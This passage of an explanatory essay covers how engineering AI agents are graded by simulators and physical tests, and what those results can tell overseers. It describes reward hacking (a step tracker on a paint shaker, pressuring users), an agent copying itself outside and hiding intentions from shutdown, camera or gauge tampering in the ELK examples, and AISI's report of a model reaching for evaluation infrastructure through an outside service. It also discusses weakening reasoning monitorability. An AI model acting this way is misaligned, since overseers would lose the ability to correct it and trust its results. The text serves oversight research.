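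The narrow interval describes Sonnet 5.5's performance on these 26 devices, so estimating its performance on photonic design more generally requires the wide one. Sonnet 5.5 failed the four-port switch in all three runs. A fourth attempt would probably fail too, and it would give no information about how the model would handle a laser, which the test doesn't include.

About 93% of the variance in Sonnet 5.5's scores comes from differences between tasks, and the other 7% comes from differences between runs of the same task. With K runs of each task, the variance of the average is proportional to

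(0.93 + 0.07/K) / (number of tasks)

Going from one run per task to three therefore narrows the interval by only about 2%, so 26 tasks with three runs each give about the same precision as 27 tasks with one run each. Using the same 78 runs on 78 different tasks would narrow the interval by 42%.

Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because the tasks are not fully independent. Twelve of the 16 photonic Design tasks come in six pairs, such as the four-wavelength chip and its eight-wavelength version. The 44 expert-written tasks in PLE share 12 project folders, so an agent that misreads one project's drawings may lose marks on several tasks. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, those 44 tasks would provide about as much statistical information as 29 independent ones.

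Measuring performance on a single task still requires repeated runs. In PLE, Claude Opus 5.5's score on a single task varied by 15.4 points on average over three runs in the same agent software. In 105 of 595 combinations of task and software, it varied by at least 30 points. An engineer choosing a model for one recurring job should test models on that job many times, because an average over 85 other tasks is a poor guide to performance on it.

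### Where trusted graders exist

| Field | What a grader can settle | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Photonics | light, heat and current in a specified device | steps in manufacturing that the simulator doesn't model |
| Neutron optics | how many neutrons arrive, where, and at what wavelengths | background radiation, gravity and imperfect detectors |
| Structures | whether a design meets a building code, and its cost | poor workmanship and loads outside the code |
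| Circuits | the signals and power use of a layout | how the assembled chip behaves |
| Molecular biology | binding, colony counts and protein yield | effects on a patient |

These fields have good graders because their equations are well established or a standard instrument measures the result, but coverage is limited even within them. Han and colleagues count only 13 of EngDesign's tasks and three of Frontier-Eng's 47 as involving professional electrical, civil, structural or mechanical engineering. Momeni and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a general measure of engineering ability.

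Graders mostly rely on assumptions to account for long-term effects. One PLE task asks for cooling equipment with the lowest cost over 25 years. A program can calculate that cost at once from assumed prices and running hours, so the grader can check the agent's arithmetic and its choice of equipment. But nobody will know for 25 years whether those assumptions were right.

Social effects are harder to include. Another PLE task is to lay out a campus around protected wetlands. A program can measure the distance from each road to the wetland, but it can't predict whether people will use the paths or the neighbours will object. Engineers have no simulator of such reactions that they trust as much as a heat-flow calculation. Experiments with people can measure some of these reactions, but slowly and often imprecisely. Active Site's eight-week trial with laboratory novices, for example, couldn't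 rule out a large effect in either direction.

Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a design passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Running that many would take about 17 minutes of neutron simulation, five months on Ginkgo's robots or nearly four years in the A-Lab. An aircraft that completed all 34 of OWE-Bench's hidden flights could still fail on about 8% of similar flights. Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical, but no number of simulated flights will reveal a battery fire if the program has no equations for one.

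### What selection and fixed layouts leave out

Cole and colleagues narrowed about 400 candidate tasks to the 26 in OWE-Bench by removing those on which leading agents did well, along with any that had unreliable graders, were open to exploits or lacked the approval of three reviewers. An employer therefore can't infer from the scores what share of ordinary engineering work an agent could do.

This kind of selection can also affect the ranking. Cole and colleagues measured difficulty with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so the filter removed tasks that suited those four models. It did not use Fable 5.2, which came first. Cole and colleagues used several models to reduce the bias, but the filter may still explain some of Fable 5.2's 10-point lead, though probably not all of it.

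Many tests also fix the most important design decision in advance. In all the neutron tasks used for training, the instrument's layout is set and the agent chooses two or three numbers. Ding and Do also wrote two open tasks, which they released without scores because they don't yet have an expert rubric for them. In one, the agent must carry neutrons 30 metres from a source to a sample and can choose a straight, tapered, elliptical or expanding-and-focusing guide.

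The photonic Design tasks give the agent more freedom, but several still prescribe the design concept. For example, the four-wavelength chip must have exactly eight rings, eight heaters and 16 electrical contacts. A better design without rings would fail the validity gates before the optical simulation ran.

A fixed layout is practical because it is easier to check and can be faster to simulate. But in a real project, an early choice between two design concepts can matter more than any later adjustment to their dimensions. Tests with a fixed layout give little evidence about whether agents make that choice well.

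### Staged grading

Staged grading applies the quickest checks to every design, simulates only the designs that pass, and measures only a sample in the laboratory. Ding and Do's first level needs no simulation, their second is a short simulation, and only designs that pass both get the full simulation. The photonic test simulates performance only for designs that pass every required check, and about 40% of the final Design submissions failed one.

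An early check saves money if it costs less than the simulations it prevents:

cost of the check < share of designs it rejects × cost of the next stage

If a check rejects 40% of designs and the simulation costs $5, the check is worth running if it costs less than $2. When a simulation takes 33 milliseconds, skipping it saves almost nothing, and the early levels are useful mainly for showing the agent how far it got.

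Suppose a team has 1,000 designs to grade. For illustration, a rule check costs 1 cent per design, a simulation $5 and a laboratory measurement $200. Suppose also that the rule check rejects 40% of the designs, as in the photonic test, and that a tenth of the simulated designs meet their targets.

| Stage | Designs graded | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 1,000 | $10 |
| Simulation | 600 | $3,000 |
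| Measurement of designs that passed | 30 of 60 | $6,000 |
| Measurement of designs that failed in simulation | 10 of 540 | $2,000 |
| Total | | $11,010 |

Measuring all 1,000 designs would cost $200,000, so staging saves about 94%. The rule check accounts for only $2,000 of the savings, and nearly all the rest comes from measuring 40 designs instead of 1,000. At the A-Lab's pace, measuring only 40 would also reduce the laboratory work from about seven weeks to two days.

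The team should choose the 30 designs at random from the 60 that passed. If 27 of the 30 work, a pass from the simulator is right about 90% of the time for designs of this kind, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 97%. Testing the 30 highest-scoring designs would not support that estimate, because the highest scores tend to be inflated.

The team needs to measure the ten rejected designs to estimate how many good designs the simulator rejects. If one of the ten works, the best estimate is that 54 of the 540 rejected designs would have worked, about as many as the simulator correctly passed. With only ten measurements, however, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so the team would do well to measure more of the rejected designs next.

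## What physical outcomes can tell an overseer

A team that measures a random sample of an agent's designs learns how far to trust the simulator, even if nobody on the team understands how the agent came up with them. This helps people who oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. An engineer who can't follow an AI system's calculations for a bridge can still park lorries on the finished bridge and measure how far it sags.

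### The case for rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) turn this into a general argument about how AI should learn. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an agent's proposal is good before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained on such verdicts can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. People can supply these too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was dry, rather than grading the recipe on paper.

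They also argue that an agent trained to match the experts of 300 years ago would have treated physical problems in Newton's terms, and that closer agreement with those experts wouldn't have led it to quantum mechanics. Physicists developed that theory by running experiments and revising their principles.

Laboratory work with GPT-5 gives this some support. Its best cloning recipe included a step that biologists usually avoid, and some of the best protein recipes came from experiments that an AI reviewer had scored poorly. Silver and Sutton also suggest rewards from a materials simulator for an agent that seeks a stronger material, but this example is weaker because people chose the simulator's equations. The rewards therefore also depend on human judgement made in advance, and the agent can't learn about effects that the equations leave out.

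Periodic Labs, a start-up that builds automated laboratories for AI systems to control, relies on real experiments. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes its launch statement: "New knowledge is created when ideas are found to be consistent with reality." One of its investors, a16z, makes the stronger claim in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that when you predict a material's properties and then make the material, "you know definitively whether you were right".

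That claim is too strong, at least for new materials. The A-Lab's diffraction patterns were real measurements, and chemists still disagreed about which compounds it had made. A failed synthesis is also ambiguous, because the predicted compound may be unstable or the furnace may have been too cool. eWeek's *AI Scientists Just Got $300M and a Robot Army* quotes Periodic making a more modest claim: "Until you try it, you're no further along."

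### The step counter on the paint shaker

Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal such as profit or step count would make a poor goal for a general-purpose system. Their proposal has two levels. If a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, a neural network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the agent learns to increase it. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust how the network combines the signals. If the agent starts to cause distress, the user's feedback should change the reward before the agent does much harm.

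Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that if the reward counts steps registered on a wearable tracker, the agent can raise it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Adding the user's feedback gives the agent another signal to exploit, because it could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. If every available combination of signals rewards some dangerous behaviour, a clever system for choosing between them doesn't help.

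He adds a second problem, which could arise even with a perfect reward. The agents he describes choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and training corrects that estimate only after a plan has run. If the estimate is wrongly high for a plan in which the agent copies itself to an outside computer, the correction comes after the copy has escaped.

Developers already deal with misbehaving agents by switching them off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes agrees that this works today, and in the comments under his post he expects it to fix the dishonesty of models like OpenAI's o3. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee being switched off and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions. So the disagreement is mostly about future agents that learn nearly all their behaviour through reinforcement, rather than today's language models.

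The first part of his argument is well supported. The leaked neutron beam was similar to the paint shaker, since it raised the count without producing the scattering that the count was meant to measure. The part about concealment is inferred from how planning works, and it depends heavily on what the agent can influence. An agent that submits a frozen chip layout to a sealed evaluator can do little to affect the reading afterward, while one that manages someone's health for years or runs a laboratory has many more ways to do so.

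Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also argue that slow physical experiments are a safeguard, because a drug trial takes time however clever the system that designed the drug. That safeguard is much weaker when the reward comes from a simulator that grades a design in a thirtieth of a second.

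### Rewarding steps instead of results

Rewarding only the final result is called outcome supervision. An alternative is process supervision, which means rewarding each step that a reviewer judges to be sound.

Suppose an agent designing a bridge enters half the true traffic load and later enters half the true strength of the steel. The errors roughly cancel and the bridge passes. In the usual form of GRPO, the training program applies the same adjustment to everything in an attempt, so a pass makes both mistakes more likely next time. The mistakes won't cancel on every bridge, so training should eventually discourage them, but this takes many attempts. A reviewer who checks each step could mark both errors the first time.

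| Case | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| A step looks wrong but works | rewards it | discourages it |
| A step looks right but fails | discourages it | rewards it |
| A trick raises the reading, and the reviewer doesn't understand it | rewards it | gives it no credit, if the reviewer is strict |
| A step would cause permanent damage | penalises it afterwards | can stop it beforehand, if the reviewer spots it |

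Byrnes notes that two groups at Google DeepMind seem to want opposite things. Silver and Sutton hope AI will find effective strategies that people don't understand. Their colleagues who developed MONA, a training method that rewards each step by an overseer's forecast of its value instead of by its later results, describe such strategies as a hazard. Byrnes thinks both groups are describing the same ability, which helps performance and harms safety. He regretfully considers MONA too limiting for the most capable systems.

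Process supervision fails when the reviewer can't tell a good step from a bad one, and physical grading became attractive because of that same problem. Process supervision therefore needs evidence that its reviewers can recognise bad work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had AI judges score whether agents planned experiments that could distinguish between rival hypotheses. Two judges both gave full marks to 21 records, and each of two human experts agreed with them on 20. But no record got zero from both judges, so the study couldn't check whether they recognise a really bad plan.

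A program can sometimes grade the process instead. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) gives agents a simulator that may be deliberately wrong or too coarse, and scores both how they investigate and what they conclude, without an AI judge. This is possible because it keeps to a single domain, which lets its makers know the exact truth.

### When the readings look good and the thing itself has gone wrong

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem for any grader that uses instruments. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some actions produce good pictures because things go well, and others because they interfere with the cameras.

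The usual example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* discusses how to distinguish a model's prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay. A person who sees only the camera image can't tell these apart, but the model may well represent the difference internally, because it has to foresee the tampering to predict the image.

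Training the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" would not reliably solve this problem, because people have to label the training examples by looking at the pictures. The model might learn to report whether the diamond is there, or whether a person watching the cameras would think so. The two give the same answers on every example that people can label correctly, so the labels don't favour the honest one. Moya and colleagues' proof about training records has the same structure, because there too the evidence looks identical whether or not the answers are right.

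An agent can make measurements misleading without touching an instrument. Suppose a bridge has six strain gauges and an agent searches for a design that minimises the highest reading. It can do that by making the bridge stronger or by moving the stress to a joint without a gauge. All six gauges would work correctly in both cases.

More instruments help if they fail for different reasons. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* discusses holding back some sensor data as a check, and suggests that this works best when fooling the held-back sensors takes work unrelated to fooling the others. If three checks each miss a certain kind of fault 10% of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand cases if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same cases. On the bridge, a seventh strain gauge in a secret place would help somewhat, but a survey of how far the whole deck sags would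 probably help more, because moving the stress to another joint doesn't hide the sag.

Tampered readings can be identical to genuine ones, as *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* also notes, and analyzing them further is then useless. Current graders seem far from that extreme. People discovered the evolved radio receiver with an oscilloscope, and they found the weakness in the neutron task by looking at a list of winning designs. But in each case they understood the device well enough to know what to check, and overseers of a more capable system may not.

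### What a passing result covers

Even accurate instruments measure only what someone chose to test. Suppose a steel road bridge passes a load test in which 60 tonnes of lorries stand on it for a day and it sags less than the limit. The result covers only that bridge's sag, under that load and in that day's weather. It doesn't cover a second bridge built from the same drawings, which could have a bad weld.

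Slow damage is the clearest gap. If 1,000 lorries cross the bridge each day, it has to survive about 18 million crossings in 50 years, and each one slightly strains the welds. A common rule for welded steel is that the number of crossings it can survive falls with the cube of the stress. If one weld carries 20% more stress than the designers intended, its life is shorter by a factor of

1.2³ = 1.73

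so a weld meant to last 50 years lasts about 29. The bridge's sag would barely change, and the load test would give the same pass.

Passing also doesn't show whether the agent's explanation is right. Suppose the agent attributes the bridge's stiffness to its deck when the steel railings provide much of it. This bridge is safe anyway, but an engineer who trusts the explanation may give the next one glass railings. To test the explanation, someone has to try a case where it and rival explanations predict different results, such as a scale model without railings.

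A pass also doesn't reveal the model's aims. A model that tries to build safe bridges and a model that tries only to pass load tests will submit similar designs when the test is good, and different designs where the test has a gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example from computer security, in which it accidentally set up an evaluation that was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A grader that recorded only whether the model solved the task would have given it the same zero as a model that stopped and reported the fault.

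Outcome grading can only happen after the outcome, so if an action is harmful and can't be undone, the grade comes too late to prevent the harm. An overseer can instead simulate the action, try it on a small scale or have someone review the plan, but each of these again requires trusting a model of the world or a reader's judgement.

### Less written reasoning to read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers have searched this text for bad assumptions and intentions, but it is becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

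One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems of about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate team tested the model on a broader set of tasks. They estimated that it solves half of the tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, though the task length could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because the model came close to the limit of what their test could measure. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

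The trend probably won't reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent, although it calls its measures imperfect.

An engineering agent that writes down no reasoning still leaves a record of its actions. A chip design, for example, takes an agent up to two hours of writing code and running simulations, all of which is recorded. Cole and colleagues counted an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands showed it, and that rule would work just as well without written reasoning. But a reviewer would lose the text that explains why the agent made a particular change.

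If an overseer loses access to an AI system's reasoning, physical tests can replace some of the lost evidence about whether a design works. They are a poor replacement for evidence about the system's reasons and aims, because a passing result doesn't show what those were. The overseer may therefore be well informed about a bridge but know little about the system that designed it.

### Grading the reviewers

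Physical results could also show how good the reviewers are. A test of this kind would have four steps:

1. Collect designs that the reviewers could not have produced themselves, including failures that look convincing.
2. Show the reviewers each design and the agent's report, but not the result.
3. Ask them how likely the design is to pass.
4. Simulate or build every design, and compare.

The key doesn't depend on anyone's expertise, so it still works when no available expert can judge the work. Tests of AI reviewers often use human opinion instead. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings of scientific ideas. The judges gave nearly everything a middling-to-good mark, whereas the experts marked weak ideas harshly. The judges agreed with the experts about which of two ideas was better only 53% to 61% of the time, where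 guessing would give 50%. In *TO-Agents* (2026), an AI judge of structural designs often gave a middle mark to designs that people considered poor. These results are bad signs, but nobody built the structures or tested the ideas for these comparisons, so they can't show who was right when the judge and the people disagreed.

A few experiments have tested parts of the idea. *WMEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that generate simulated worlds, checks its object-tracking software against exact positions in a simulator, but checks its AI judge of cause and effect against an answer key that people reviewed. The judge matched that key 88.4% of the time and, when asked again, gave the same answer 96.8% of the time, so some of its errors are probably consistent and repeated questioning wouldn't expose them. Ginkgo's protein project also had an AI reviewer, but too much else changed between rounds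 to show whether the reviewer's scores were useful.

The closest is Jiang and colleagues' test, in which 58.43% of the building designs that an AI judge accepted broke the code. That sounds like a hopeless judge, but the figure depends on how many good designs the judge had to choose from. If it accepted 80% of the compliant designs, the possibilities include these:

| Share of proposed designs that met the code | Share of failing designs that the judge accepted |
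|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 42% | 80% |

In the first row, the judge distinguishes good designs from bad quite well, but few of the designs are good. In the last row, it does no better than chance. Researchers must also run the designs the judge rejected to tell these two cases apart.

Shanehsazzadeh's protein designs would be a good test for reviewers, because laboratories have already measured which ones bind. Only about 27% did, so a reviewer who rejected every design would be right about 73% of the time, which makes accuracy a bad measure of skill. Suppose a reviewer accepted 60% of the binders and 20% of the rest. Their accuracy would be only 75%, but 52% of the designs they accepted would bind, compared with 27% of designs picked at random. The difference between the two acceptance rates, 40 percentage points here, is a much better measure. AI reviewers would need to be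 tested on designs whose results weren't in their training data.

The same key could test oversight methods, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores a method by how far it favours truth-telling over deception. One system could argue that a bridge will hold and another that it won't, and a load test would show which was telling the truth. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems is unlikely to help with the kind of AI he expects next. Tests on current models could show whether such methods work now, but they can't settle whether he is right.

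*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, says an AI judge should replace human scoring only after someone has measured its rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection on relevant failures. That measurement must be independent of any rewards used in training.

The main uncertainty is whether a reviewer's skill carries over to other kinds of work. Overseers most need good reviewers for work that simulators and measurements can't check, such as a 25-year plan or advice on policy, and someone who can spot a bad protein design may not be good at reviewing such work. Researchers could partly test this by choosing reviewers on their record with proteins, then testing them on bridges and optical chips, where a simulator can still check the answers.
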